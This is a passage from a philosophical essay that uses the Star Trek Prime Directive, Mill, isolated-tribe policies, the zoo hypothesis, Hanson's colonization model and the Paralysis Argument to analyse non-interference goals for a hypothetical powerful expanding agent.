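In the *Star Trek* episode "Pen Pals", violent earthquakes threaten a planet, and a girl there calls for help by radio. Captain Picard decides that her call permits an exception to the Prime Directive. His crew stops the earthquakes without the inhabitants' knowledge and erases the girl's memory of the ship. In "Homeward", a planet is about to lose its atmosphere, nobody has called for help, and Picard is prepared to let everyone die. Starfleet has by then allowed sixty other peoples to die out. A Federation observer disobeys and secretly moves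 one village to another world, keeping the villagers inside a simulation of their own landscape during the journey. One villager finds his way out of the simulation, learns what has happened and kills himself.

Picard elsewhere justifies the directive by saying that interference with less developed civilizations has always been disastrous. *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* (Freitas, 1977) reports a similar claim by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that societies on Earth with inferior technology invariably collapsed on meeting superior ones. The historian William McNeill thought contact need not have drastic effects if people were free to accept or reject what it offered, but expected it to end human civilization as we know it if they had no choice. Still, harm is a poor reason to refuse a rescue, because contact can hardly do worse than the death of everyone on the planet, and a secret rescue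 avoids most of the harm. The villager's suicide is terrible, but without the rescue he and all his neighbours would have suffocated.

If self-determination protects a people's choices, it is no reason to let an asteroid hit them, because diverting the asteroid overrides no decision and lets them go on making decisions. Nuclear war is a harder case, because an outsider who stopped it would override somebody's orders, even though most of the victims would not have chosen the war. Protecting people secretly also limits their choices, because they can't ask a protector to stop if they don't know they have one.

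Alternatively, one might value a people's own course and count whatever happens to them without outside help as part of it. Any rescue is then interference, even a secret one. This seems to be the idea behind Picard's decision in "Homeward". It is odd to say that the people concerned have a right not to be rescued, since they would almost certainly waive it. But an agent could have non-interference of this kind as a final goal, wanting each world's history to be free of outside causes much as Elliot wants a forest to have a natural origin.

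The argument from ignorance is that outsiders misjudge what others need. Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012) discusses an older wording of the directive, which forbids giving advantages to a society that cannot handle them "wisely", and raises the question of who could judge an alien society's wisdom after so short an acquaintance. This ignorance is a good reason not to redesign the society's government, but a much weaker reason not to stop its planet from breaking up, because the outsider knows what will happen if it does nothing. It is still a reason to check that the disaster is real and to choose the smallest action that would work.

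The arguments from harm and ignorance are also weaker for a very powerful agent, because both depend on how badly the agent would do if it intervened. An agent that understood an alien society well and could predict the effects of contact would lose most of its reason to stay away. Both arguments also give instrumental reasons, which restrain an agent because it cares about how the other people fare. Only valuing a people's own course, on either interpretation, could make non-interference a final goal.

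### The case against the directive

In *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, Dvorsky (2007) attacks the idea that a natural course of events deserves respect. His main example is "Dear Doctor", an episode set before Starfleet has adopted the directive. A disease has killed more than 12 million Valakians in a year, and the ship's doctor expects it to wipe out their species in less than two centuries. He finds a cure but withholds it, because the disease is genetic and a second species on the planet, which is immune, seems to be on the rise. The captain agrees, and they leave.

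Dvorsky replies that the natural course of things is only a polite name for "cruel, indifferent and unconscious processes". Doctors don't refuse to treat cystic fibrosis because it is genetic, and he sees no reason to favour one sentient species over another for its evolutionary prospects. He is surely right about the episode. But the Valakians had asked for a cure, so withholding it did nothing for their self-determination. His argument therefore works against the view that history should run without outside causes, but not against the right to choose.

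His own proposal is less convincing. If attempts to help other societies have gone badly, he wants the Federation to improve its methods and keep trying until it succeeds. But its failures would harm the societies it was trying to help. Colonial governments also believed they were helping, and they often noticed their failures after everyone else had.

The philosopher David Pearce, who advocates using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, discussed the directive in an interview released as IEET's *Star Trek, the Prime Directive and Paradise Engineering* (2014). His goal conflicts with non-interference even when no disaster threatens, because a civilization may succeed for a long time and still contain enormous suffering. A defender of self-determination can answer that outsiders should offer relief and let people refuse it. But making the offer requires contact, and it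 doesn't help infants or animals, who can't ask for relief or refuse it.

An article in The Conversation objects to any rule without exceptions. Starfleet's crews must either obey with terrible results, as when they decline to cure a plague, or invent reasons why the rule doesn't apply, as Kirk does with his computers. One possible reply is that a strict rule can still be the best policy for people who overrate their own judgement, because they will make too many exceptions if allowed to make any. That is a sensible reason to bind fallible captains, but it gives an agent with excellent judgement little reason to bind itself.

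### Mill and the isolated peoples

In "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against using foreign armies to free a people from its own rulers. He thought that people show they are fit for freedom by struggling and taking risks for it, and that freedom they receive from outsiders will not last. He allowed some exceptions, such as a state intervening to counter another state's intervention, or neighbours stepping in to end a long civil war that neither side can win.

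Kirk uses the argument about counter-intervention in the episode "A Private Little War". The Klingons, a rival empire, have secretly armed one side in a planet's conflict, so he arms the other. This starts an arms race, which viewers in 1968 could compare with Vietnam. Intervening under Mill's exception restores a balance of power, but it leaves the people on the planet much further from the course they would have taken alone.

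Mill also restricted his principle to nations he considered civilized. He believed that "barbarous" peoples could benefit from foreign rule, and he had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India. Starfleet, by contrast, gives its strictest protection to the least developed societies. Mill's argument is about how a people becomes free, so it provides no reason to let an asteroid kill them.

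Modern policies towards isolated peoples resemble the Prime Directive more closely. In 1987 Brazil stopped trying to contact isolated tribes and began protecting their land instead. India bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have often driven visitors away with arrows. Peru also had a policy of avoiding contact and keeping intruders out of reserves. Then members of the Mashco Piro, an isolated people in its Amazon region, began appearing on riverbanks. Michaud describes the difficulties in 2015. Tour operators were selling "human safaris", some of the tribespeople seemed to want goods, and others shot arrows. Raiders killed two people in a nearby village. The government planned to increase patrols and to make contact only if the tribespeople showed they were willing to talk.

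The main reason for these policies is disease. In *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (2015), Robert Walker, Lisa Sattenspiel and Kim Hill compiled records of 117 epidemics among 59 indigenous societies. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people between 1875 and 2008, about three quarters of them through measles, influenza and malaria. Death rates fell over the period, and also as more time passed after a society's first peaceful contact. So the danger is greatest soon after contact begins, when doctors could do most to reduce it.

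The anthropologists Walker and Hill argued in a *Science* editorial the same year that governments should make controlled contact with isolated groups. They doubted that these groups could survive in the long run, and thought that accidental meetings with loggers or miners would be far more dangerous than a planned one with medical staff. "A well-designed contact can be quite safe," they wrote. Opponents called the proposal dangerous and misleading. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, argued that isolated groups can thrive if governments protect their land, and that outsiders have no right to decide to end their isolation.

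This dispute is partly about facts, such as how safe a planned contact would be and whether a government can keep loggers out, and partly about what the isolated people want. The Peruvian case makes the second question hard for both sides, because members of the same group appeared to want different things, and outsiders could hardly find out more without talking to them. Freitas makes the same point about Haley's rule, arguing that we must interact with aliens to learn how they wish to be treated, and that the interaction may do the damage we hoped to avoid.

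The evidence on disease also applies poorly to space, because Amazonian epidemics spread between members of the same species, and a sterile machine would carry no influenza. The cultural harms might still be serious, but if McNeill is right, they may depend on how contact happens. Isolated peoples who see aeroplanes overhead also already know something of the outside world, whereas Starfleet's rule is meant to keep civilizations ignorant of it.

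### What remains open to use

If a powerful agent has a final goal that other civilizations follow their own course, how much of space is closed to it depends on how large an area the goal protects around each civilization. The Prime Directive mainly covers planets, which leaves the other planets and asteroids in the same system available. Robert McCall and Isaac Asimov suggested in 1974 that a starfaring species might leave an intelligent species' asteroid belt alone out of respect. In the same year, Sylvia Engdahl argued that colonists should avoid an intelligent species' entire solar system because that species will someday need it. Freitas includes both proposals in his list.

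Even Engdahl's rule would restrict an expanding agent very little. If one star system in a thousand had an intelligent species (a made-up figure), the agent could still use the other 99.9%. Some writers have proposed much weaker protection for inhabited worlds. In 1963 the lawyers Myres McDougal, Harold Lasswell and Ivan Vlasic endorsed "minimum interference" but also recommended colonizing places "very sparsely inhabited by people of inferior culture".

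The ban on revealing that other worlds have inhabitants could restrict an agent far more. Freitas points out that just knowing of an advanced species might disturb a society's development. An agent that dismantled stars or covered them with energy collectors would change the night sky of any planet in view, and astronomers there would eventually notice. A strict version of the goal would therefore rule out visible engineering across a large region around every inhabited world, even those whose inhabitants have not yet invented the telescope. It would still allow hidden mining, or work so distant that its light would reach the inhabitants' world only after they were gone. The zoo hypothesis, that aliens are hiding from us for our own good, assumes roughly this kind of restraint.

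Worlds with life but no minds are less clearly protected, because microbes can't hold a right to choose. The older wording of the directive refers to the development of "alien life and culture", which could include microbes, but it bases the protection on the right of each sentient species to its cultural evolution. Sagan went further, writing that if there is life on Mars, Mars belongs to the Martians, "even if the Martians are only microbes". McKay, whose ethic favors expanding life, held that people would even have a duty to help Martian life spread, which is nearly the opposite of non-interference.

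The article in The Conversation rejects both as too sweeping. It considers a case in which Mars has only microbes, scientists have answered their most pressing questions about them, and people could transform or mine the planet at the microbes' expense. It argues that where compromise is impossible, people should put human interests first, because humans have high moral value, the microbes have much less or none, and the benefit might be a second Earth. The article still recommends strong precautions at first, because the microbes would be extremely valuable to science. On this view, an agent that had already studied the microbes and wanted the planet's material for something worthwhile would have little reason to leave them alone.

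A goal of protecting development itself would stop it, because the microbes might have intelligent descendants in a few billion years. The same reasoning applies to lifeless planets that might produce life, and perhaps to gas clouds that might form such planets. Few of the usual arguments for non-interference extend this far, because nobody exists yet to harm or overrule. But a goal this broad could put a large part of the universe off limits to the agent, particularly if a small chance of life were enough to protect a place.

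None of these versions protects sterile worlds that will stay sterile. The lawyers in Freitas's list who considered vacant planets mostly treated them as open to occupation or use, although Haley wrote in 1963 of keeping the extraterrestrial environment "as intact as possible" along with its inhabitants. To protect a barren asteroid for its own sake, an agent would need a value like Rolston's or Sullivan's.

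Non-interference can give an agent a reason to travel. An agent that doesn't know which worlds are inhabited has to find out before it can safely use any of them, and a quiet civilization may look like an empty planet from a great distance. The agent would need telescopes, and then probably probes. Starfleet's crews need the Prime Directive because their mission is to seek out new civilizations.

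## Keeping one's own hands off, or keeping the world untouched

A Starfleet captain who obeys the Prime Directive may have to watch an empire overrun a hundred worlds. Someone who wanted those worlds left undisturbed by anyone would want the captain to stop the empire, even if that required some interference.

The captain's goal is agent-relative: "I must not interfere." The other goal is agent-neutral: "There should be as little interference as possible, whoever does it." An agent alone in the universe would behave in much the same way under either goal, but if others might expand, the two goals can require opposite actions.

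### Whose interference counts

Derek Parfit introduced the two terms in 1984. He called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the idea to Thomas Nagel, who had proposed a test in 1970. Write out the general principle behind a reason, using *p* for whoever has the reason, and see whether *p* turns up in the condition. Suppose I have reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. The principle might be either of these:

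- If an act will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote it.
- If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote it.

The first is agent-neutral, because it would give me equal reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call as much as my friend would. The second is agent-relative, because it gives each of us reason to phone our own friends. The same distinction applies to non-interference. "If an act will reduce interference, *p* has reason to promote it" is agent-neutral, whereas "If an act will reduce *p*'s interference, *p* has reason to promote it" is agent-relative.

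An agent-relative goal also has to specify what counts as the agent. A machine whose only goal was not to disturb the asteroids itself could build a second machine to mine them, unless the goal covered any machines it builds, copies of itself and agents it hires.

### A thousand stars and a possible rival

In an example invented for this report, an agent lives near 1,000 untouched star systems, and there is a 20% chance that a rival will come and consume them all. The agent can build guard posts, which would use up 10 of the systems and fail to stop a rival 5% of the time.

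If the agent stays home, the expected loss is 20% of 1,000, or 200 systems. If it builds the posts, it uses up 10 systems itself. There is then a 1% chance (5% of 20%) that a rival gets past the guards and consumes the other 990, which adds 9.9 to the expected loss.

| | Systems the agent uses up | Expected loss to the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Build guard posts | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |

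An agent-neutral preserver builds the posts because it wants the smallest total. An agent-relative one wants the smallest number in the first column, so it would stay at home even if the rival were certain to come.

The agent-neutral preserver does better by guarding other systems even if a rival is unlikely. If the chance of a rival is *p*, staying at home loses 1,000*p* systems and guarding loses 10 + 49.5*p*, so guarding is better whenever *p* is above about 1.05%. If the guard posts failed half the time, the threshold would still be only about 2%. If they used up 100 systems instead of 10, it would rise to about 10.5%. Few agents could be 99% sure that nobody will come for a thousand stars over billions of years, so an agent whose posts used up few systems would probably expand without having seen any sign of a rival.

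Two agent-neutral preservers could even end up guarding against each other, though they have the same aim. If neither can tell what the other wants, each has to treat the other as a possible consumer of stars. Together they then use up 20 systems to prevent something neither would have done, when one set of posts would have been enough for both.

The example is about preservation, and a non-interference goal would give no reason to guard lifeless systems. If they were 1,000 inhabited worlds instead, the calculation would be similar but incomplete, because the rival may be a civilization too. Guards who turn it back interfere with it, and an agent with an agent-neutral non-interference goal has to count that interference against guarding the worlds.

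### One breach to prevent five

Building the guard posts means spoiling a few systems so that a rival won't spoil many more. Moral philosophers have long argued about acts with this structure. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a person who could violate someone's rights, for example by injuring or killing him, and thereby stop two other people from doing the same to two other victims. Most people think this would be wrong. Deontological moral theories agree, because they contain constraints, which are rules against certain acts that hold even when breaking them would have better results. The paradox is that if violations are so bad, it seems strange to forbid an act that leads to fewer of them.

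One defence is that obligations belong to particular people. Each of the three is obliged not to violate anyone, and stopping the other two from breaking their obligations does not excuse the first for breaking hers. *Deontological ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar point about parents, who have special reason to care for their own children and not just to promote parental care wherever they can.

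Another defence appeals to the dignity of the victims, which many deontologists hold we should respect rather than promote. On this view, you respect people by not using them, and reducing the total number of people used doesn't make up for using one of them.

The appeal to dignity extends fairly easily to alien civilizations but much less easily to an asteroid, because using an asteroid as a means wrongs nobody. So an agent that refuses to spoil one barren world to save five has to rely on the first defence, or on a simple wish not to do the spoiling itself.

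The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, raises a newer objection, about what everybody else should hope for. Suppose that Protagonist can prevent five murders only by killing a sixth person. A "robust" deontologist thinks that onlookers should want him to refrain. A "quiet" deontologist thinks that the constraint concerns only Protagonist, and that onlookers may hope he does whatever has the best results. Chappell argues that the robust view contradicts itself. In slightly simplified form, the argument compares four outcomes:

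- Five Killings: Protagonist refrains, and the five murders go ahead.
- One Killing to Prevent Five: he kills one person, and the five survive.
- Failed Prevention: he kills one person to save the five, but they die anyway.
- Six Killings: he kills one person for no good reason, and the five die as well.

It then runs as follows.

1. On the robust view, an onlooker may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
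2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly better than Failed Prevention, where "vastly" means by more than the badness of one ordinary murder. The difference between them is five murders.
3. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, since Protagonist at least meant well.
4. So an onlooker may regard Five Killings as vastly better than Six Killings.
5. But those two outcomes differ by only one ordinary murder, so the difference can't be vast.

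A robust deontologist could resist the argument by denying step 2, but would then have to say that once Protagonist has killed, it doesn't matter very much whether the five live, which is hard to accept. In a follow-up, *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell reports that nearly every deontologist who commented on the original paper chose the quiet view, and that one leading journal rejected the paper on the grounds that its conclusion was obvious.

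Chappell objects to the quiet view because it makes morality something we shouldn't want other people to follow. That may be a serious problem for a moral theory, but an agent can coherently have a goal without wanting others to share it. A sprinter can want to win without wanting her rivals to win. Likewise, an agent can want never to interfere and have no view about what anyone else does.

The distinction does affect how such an agent would behave towards a rival. A quiet non-interferer has no reason to stop the rival or even argue with it. A robust one wants the rival to hold back and may try to persuade it, but still stays at home if only interference would stop the rival.

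### Writing a constraint as a utility function

The theorems about resources in the first section describe agents that maximize a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A constraint forbids an act whatever the outcome, but it can still take this form if the description of an outcome includes who did what. Nagel uses "promote" so broadly that performing an act trivially promotes it, so by not interfering I promote my own non-interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treating every moral principle as an aim is controversial, because some theories treat principles as limits on how people may pursue their aims. This dispute makes little difference for predicting what an agent will do.

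Let *m* be the number of systems that I disturb and *r* the number that everyone else disturbs. The agent-neutral preserver maximizes −(*m* + *r*), and the agent-relative one maximizes −*m*. In between is an agent that minds both but minds its own disturbance more:

U = −(w·m + r).

An agent with *w* = 1 is the agent-neutral preserver. In the example, guarding carries a penalty of 10*w* + 9.9 and staying at home carries a penalty of 200, so the agent stays at home if *w* is above about 19. If the rival were certain to come, *w* would have to be above about 95. For any finite *w*, the agent would choose guarding if enough stars were at stake. An absolute constraint needs a different rule, such as ranking plans by *m* alone and using *r* only to break ties. The regional model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares can't express either rule, because it doesn't record who changed a region.

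An agent trying to minimize *m* over its whole history would interfere once today to prevent five of its own interferences next year. For example, it might break into a protected system to shut down old mining machines that it left running. A strict constraint forbids this. To match that constraint, the function has to count only what the agent does now, so the agent maximizes something different each day.

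### Preservers who attack

An agent-neutral preserver might do much worse than build guard posts. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) divides possible aliens into selfish ones, who give intrinsic value only to their own lives or welfare, and universalist ones, who value certain things equally wherever they occur. Universalists who value lives could still harm us, because they might calculate that our resources would support more lives without us.

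Their most relevant case is a species that values civilizations. Other things being equal, it would want ours to survive. But it might notice that humanity expands quickly and destroys other species, and conclude that we would one day do the same to other civilizations. It would prefer that we change, but if it doubted that we could, it might destroy us first to protect the rest. It would have reason to act early, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. The species might already have noticed us, since greenhouse gases alter the spectrum of light from the Earth.

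An agent that merely refused to interfere would never launch this attack. The aliens attack because they care about civilizations, and their attack is like committing one killing to prevent five, but on the scale of planets.

As a precedent, Baum and colleagues cite people who value ecosystems intrinsically and have argued that it would be better if humanity did not exist, or existed in much smaller numbers. This shows that minds can reach such a conclusion, but it is little evidence of how many would act on it. Their analysis describes scenarios for contact with aliens without estimating their probabilities, so it is not evidence that preservers are likely to attack anyone. They also give a reason to expect the opposite. Populations that live sustainably tend to protect their ecosystems, sometimes for the ecosystems' own sake, and have less need to expand in search of resources. Aliens like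 these might have no motive to harm us, unless they came to see us as a threat to others.

### The zoo and the one defector

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of intelligent life if it is common. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere but has set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes Ball's prediction that we will never find the zookeepers, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to stay hidden. In some later, more hopeful versions, they are waiting for us to reach a milestone, such as a serious programme of sending messages to the stars.

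The usual objection is that everyone has to keep the rule, since a single message or spacecraft would end our isolation. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Centauri Dreams, 2022) applies this objection to expansion. Aliens are presumably at least as varied as life on Earth, so it would be odd if they all had the same motives. One species with an urge to expand could fill the galaxy in tens of millions of years, and planets have had billions of years to produce one.

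The zoo hypothesis can survive this if at least some of the aliens stop others from interfering, as well as not interfering themselves. Those aliens would need an agent-neutral goal and the means to act on it over enormous distances.

Researchers have studied whether a galaxy-wide rule could ever have been established, with results that *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) describes as inconsistent. Hair argued in 2011 that the first civilization might have had the galaxy to itself for so long that it could set the customs of all the later ones. Forgan replied the same year, in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, that the first civilization, or at least a very early one, would have to last an extremely long time to pass its customs on to all the others.

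Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, tested the idea with a larger set of simulations. He placed civilizations at random in a ring of the galaxy between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre, and gave each a date of arrival and a lifespan. The earliest civilization leads a group. A later one joins if a signal from the leader, travelling at the speed of light, could reach its home before it arose, and if both exist long enough to communicate. The reasoning is that a young civilization that can already hear older ones will adopt their customs. Any civilization out of reach starts its own group. Forgan ran each setting 30 times and counted the groups.

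In most settings, Forgan found several "Galactic Cliques" rather than one "Galactic Club". With lifespans of around 100,000 years, about three groups formed even in the most favourable case, in which more than a thousand civilizations arrived within a few million years of one another. This is not surprising, since light takes some 65,000 years to cross the ring. With 500 civilizations, a single club required average lifespans of more than about 250,000 years, and he concludes that many cliques are likely if civilizations typically last less than a million years. One very old civilization was not enough to unite the rest. Civilizations also had to arrive close together in time, which seems unlikely unless something synchronizes evolution on planets thousands of light years apart.

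The model does not address how many civilizations exist, or whether there are any. It leaves out the movement of stars and covers only how groups begin. Cliques might later meet and agree on a rule, or one might impose it on the others. Forgan thinks that if there is a zoo, its rule was probably imposed, perhaps against the wishes or interests of much of the galaxy. We might also live in the territory of a clique opposed to contact. So the results count against a universal custom of restraint, but they are consistent with a local power that keeps everyone else out.

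### Who ends up holding the stars

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general argument that restraint by some will not leave the cosmos untouched. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes colonists who send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, build up an economy there and launch seeds of their own. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. He argues that the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those who move outward as fast as they can sustain, whatever most colonists wanted at the start.

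Suppose that one seed in a thousand survives its journey. A colony that waits until it can launch 2,000 seeds will leave two successors on average. Another colony could launch 1,000 sooner, still replace itself, and get ahead. Others can overtake that one in the same way, until there is no slack left and each colony at the front leaves just one successor on average. Any colony that uses resources for something else, or leaves part of an oasis alone, falls behind.

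Colonists who expand can come to hold most of the territory even if those who value restraint never change their minds or lose a war, because the restrained colonists aren't at the frontier when new territory opens up. Suppose that 100 colonies start with one unit of territory each, and that 99 never expand while one doubles its holdings every thousand years. After seven thousand years, that one colony holds 128 units and the other 99 colonies hold 99 units combined.

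Hanson's model puts an upper limit on the share of oases that anyone colonizes, and the wave may leave behind large regions of unused resources with few colonists still in them. That offers a preserver only some comfort, because fast-moving colonists skip whatever is not worth their time, and the richest places are the least likely to be spared.

A decade later, Hanson (2008) explained in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* what could prevent the race. Colonization would be slow if a strong and stable central government ensured for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, and if they all wanted it to be slow. The crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible, while a richer and more advanced centre can still overtake any deviants. Hanson writes that "the competition genie would be out of the bottle" once growth and innovation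 at the centre slowed and a varied enough group of colonists was far enough away to be beyond the reach of threats and rewards from home.

Hanson claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions his assumption that each seed travels a fairly short way, so that selection has many generations to work on. If the paper is right that settlers could instead travel very long distances in few generations, selection would have much less effect, and the founders' values would count for more.

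A single powerful agent that sends out exact copies of itself would be close to Hanson's case of one standard personality, so the race might never start. But if the copies can drift, an agent-neutral preserver's guards become a risk, because they are colonists already far from home and equipped to use local resources. In the earlier example, the posts are worth building only if the chance that the guards turn and consume everything is below about 18%.

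### Treaties, guards and reserves

Some arrangements fall between staying at home and taking over. An agent could make a treaty with its possible rivals, guard the stars without settling them, or limit its goal to one region.

A treaty would require nothing of an agent-relative non-interferer that it doesn't already do, so it has little to bargain with. Its rivals know that it will stay at home whether they sign or not, and if its goal is absolute, it can't threaten to come after them if they cheat. The agent-neutral preserver is in a stronger position, because it can offer not to build its guard posts. It could also promise 100 of the 1,000 systems to any rival that turned up. If it could rely on the rival to leave the others alone, its expected loss would be 20 systems (20% of 100), almost exactly the same as with guards.

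Relying on the rival is the difficult part. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, and Forgan expects trouble when one clique tries to impose a ban on contact that another rejects. Both problems are smaller while all the powers still share one solar system, where they can inspect one another and punish cheating within hours or days. A treaty made then is much more likely to hold than one between strangers a thousand light years apart.

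Guarding without settling keeps the agent's own use of resources small, much as patrols can guard an isolated people's land without building a town there. But it is less restrained than it appears, because the agent in the example uses up only 10 systems but decides what happens in all 1,000. That control is itself a large expansion, and a young civilization in the agent's territory could not leave home.

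Guards would also be harder to supply than the example suggests. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. That helps settlers, who can use the resources around them. A preserver's guards can't use the system they are protecting without spoiling it, so they must bring what they need or sacrifice nearby systems. Guarding from home would avoid this, but a target that far away would have plenty of time to move out of the way.

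Limiting the goal to one region works well only if the goal is agent-relative. An agent that wants nobody to touch a particular thousand star systems has reason to control the space around them, just as the agent that wanted the Moon untouched had reason to claim distant territory. An agent that wants only to avoid touching those systems itself has no such reason, though it also has no reason to spare anything outside them.

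A combination of the two goals might do better. An agent could want its home region protected from everyone and also refuse to interfere anywhere else. It would then defend the region with material from the parts of it that it was willing to use, without building a buffer beyond the border. If Hanson is right about the resources defence requires, the agent could hold out against invaders even after others had taken everything around it. He is less confident about long-distance weapons, which might destroy a settled oasis even when capturing it would take too many resources.

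## Can an agent that acts avoid interfering?

An agent that refuses to interfere has to know which of its acts interfere. Landing a mining fleet on an inhabited planet clearly does. But small acts also have effects, which lead to further effects, and an agent that counts all of them as interference may be unable to act without breaking its own rule. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with harm.

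### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, address people who reject consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Most of these people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who thinks so should do almost nothing for the rest of their life. They consider this conclusion absurd, and take it as a reason to revise the view that leads to it. Southan, in a *Summary* of the paper, breaks the argument into six assumptions, roughly as follows:

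1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
2. The reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equal benefit.
3. Bringing about a benefit is no better than allowing one.
4. Most of what matters about an act lies in its indirect effects over the long run.
5. We have no reason to expect that those effects will do more good than harm.
6. If we stay still, we merely allow the future to happen.

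The second assumption rests on an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, and someone is walking on the only path, which is too narrow to pass her. Most people think you may not run her over. The first assumption can't explain this by itself, because driving on would also actively save five people. So the harm you do must count for more than the benefits you bring.

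MacAskill and Mogensen use a case about medicine to show that benefits, unlike harms, don't count for more when you bring them about yourself. If they did, they might have made up for the extra weight of the harms. In the case, you have one vial of a drug, and you can either save one person with it or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the other person have it.

The fourth assumption depends on how people are conceived. A man typically releases about 200 million sperm per ejaculation, and a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilizes the egg. If you slightly slow the traffic on your way to buy milk, and another driver conceives a child that evening, it will probably be a different child than it would have been otherwise. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it affects, in any way, a total of 700,000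 days in people's lives. They accept that not every trip to the supermarket does this, though a small change to someone's day may also affect the days that follow.

Their estimate seems cautious. They assume one child per person per lifetime, and a lifetime lasts about 28,000 days, so 700,000 days should include about 25 conceptions.

Everything done by the new child, and by the people who exist because of that child, is then an indirect effect of your trip. Some of them will kill someone on the road. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. But your trip also prevents the crashes that the people who would otherwise have been born would have had, and you have no idea whether it causes more fatal crashes than it prevents.

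MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to shaking a sealed box that contains two enchanted dice, which they call the Dice of Fortuna. You receive a dollar for shaking the box. If the result is below average, you save a life. Otherwise, you kill someone. Anyone who accepts the usual constraints on doing harm should refuse to shake the box, and MacAskill and Mogensen think that driving to buy milk is much the same gamble.

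We can use made-up weights to illustrate how the assumptions combine. Suppose a death you cause counts as −2, a death you allow as −1, and a life saved as +1, whether you save it or allow it to be saved. Suppose also that you expect 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues in the future whether you go out or not. If you go out, you cause both the deaths and the rescues, and the total is −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000. If you stay still, you only allow them, and the total is −1,000 + 1,000 = 0. Saving a child on the way adds only 1. It may even lower the total, because the child will have descendants, and everything they do will be an effect of the rescue.

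### Which replies work

One reply is that you don't do harm if it comes about through somebody else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who knows that a dictator will use his weapons to murder civilians, and that a competitor will supply them if he refuses. He should still refuse, even though the murders would be the dictator's free choice. Another reply is that the chain of causes is too long and tangled for you to count as doing the harm at the end of it. They answer with a stage magician's huge box of unknown machinery. If you press the button and the machinery runs through millions of operations that end in the death of a man in the front row, you have killed him, however complicated the machinery is.

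Each of these is a good answer to the reply it addresses, but in both cases the person who acts knows what the result will be. The arms trader knows how the dictator will use the weapons, and you know that the man in the front row will die. The driver who buys milk doesn't know what the trip will cause. Someone could hold that an effect stops being your doing when it is unpredictable, remote and the result of other people's choices, even though none of these features would be enough alone.

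Perhaps the best reply for everyday acts is that a trip to buy milk makes nobody worse off in expectation. It is as likely to prevent harm to any particular person as to cause it, and you get your milk, so nobody has a complaint beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A community considers buying an ambulance that can't be stopped from running over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to run such a service, even though it might improve everyone's chance of survival. However, communities already use fast ambulances that will sometimes kill a pedestrian, and few people object. Kamm's ambulance is disturbing because it runs down a particular person to save others, which a trip to buy milk doesn't involve.

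A more technical reply is that you cannot harm people who would not have existed without your act, since it doesn't leave them worse off. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that these new people will harm others who would have existed anyway, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before there were no such others left. Their answer seems right.

They favour devoting your life to improving the very long-term future, for example by making human extinction less likely. The expected benefits might then outweigh the harms. Even a strict view of harm usually permits some harm when the benefits are large enough. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of killing one person to save billions. But this solution justifies only acts that serve the long-term future, so it makes morality extremely demanding.

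### From harm to interference

An agent that wants never to interfere is easier to paralyse than one that wants never to do harm. The argument about harm needs its second and third assumptions to prevent benefits from cancelling harms. The argument about interference doesn't need them, because saving a life changes a people's history as surely as ending one, and it doesn't matter whether the effects are good or bad on balance. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) presents the argument about harm as a challenge to its first assumption, that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it. An agent-relative non-interference goal already contains an extreme version of this assumption, since it gives the agent no reason to prevent interference by others.

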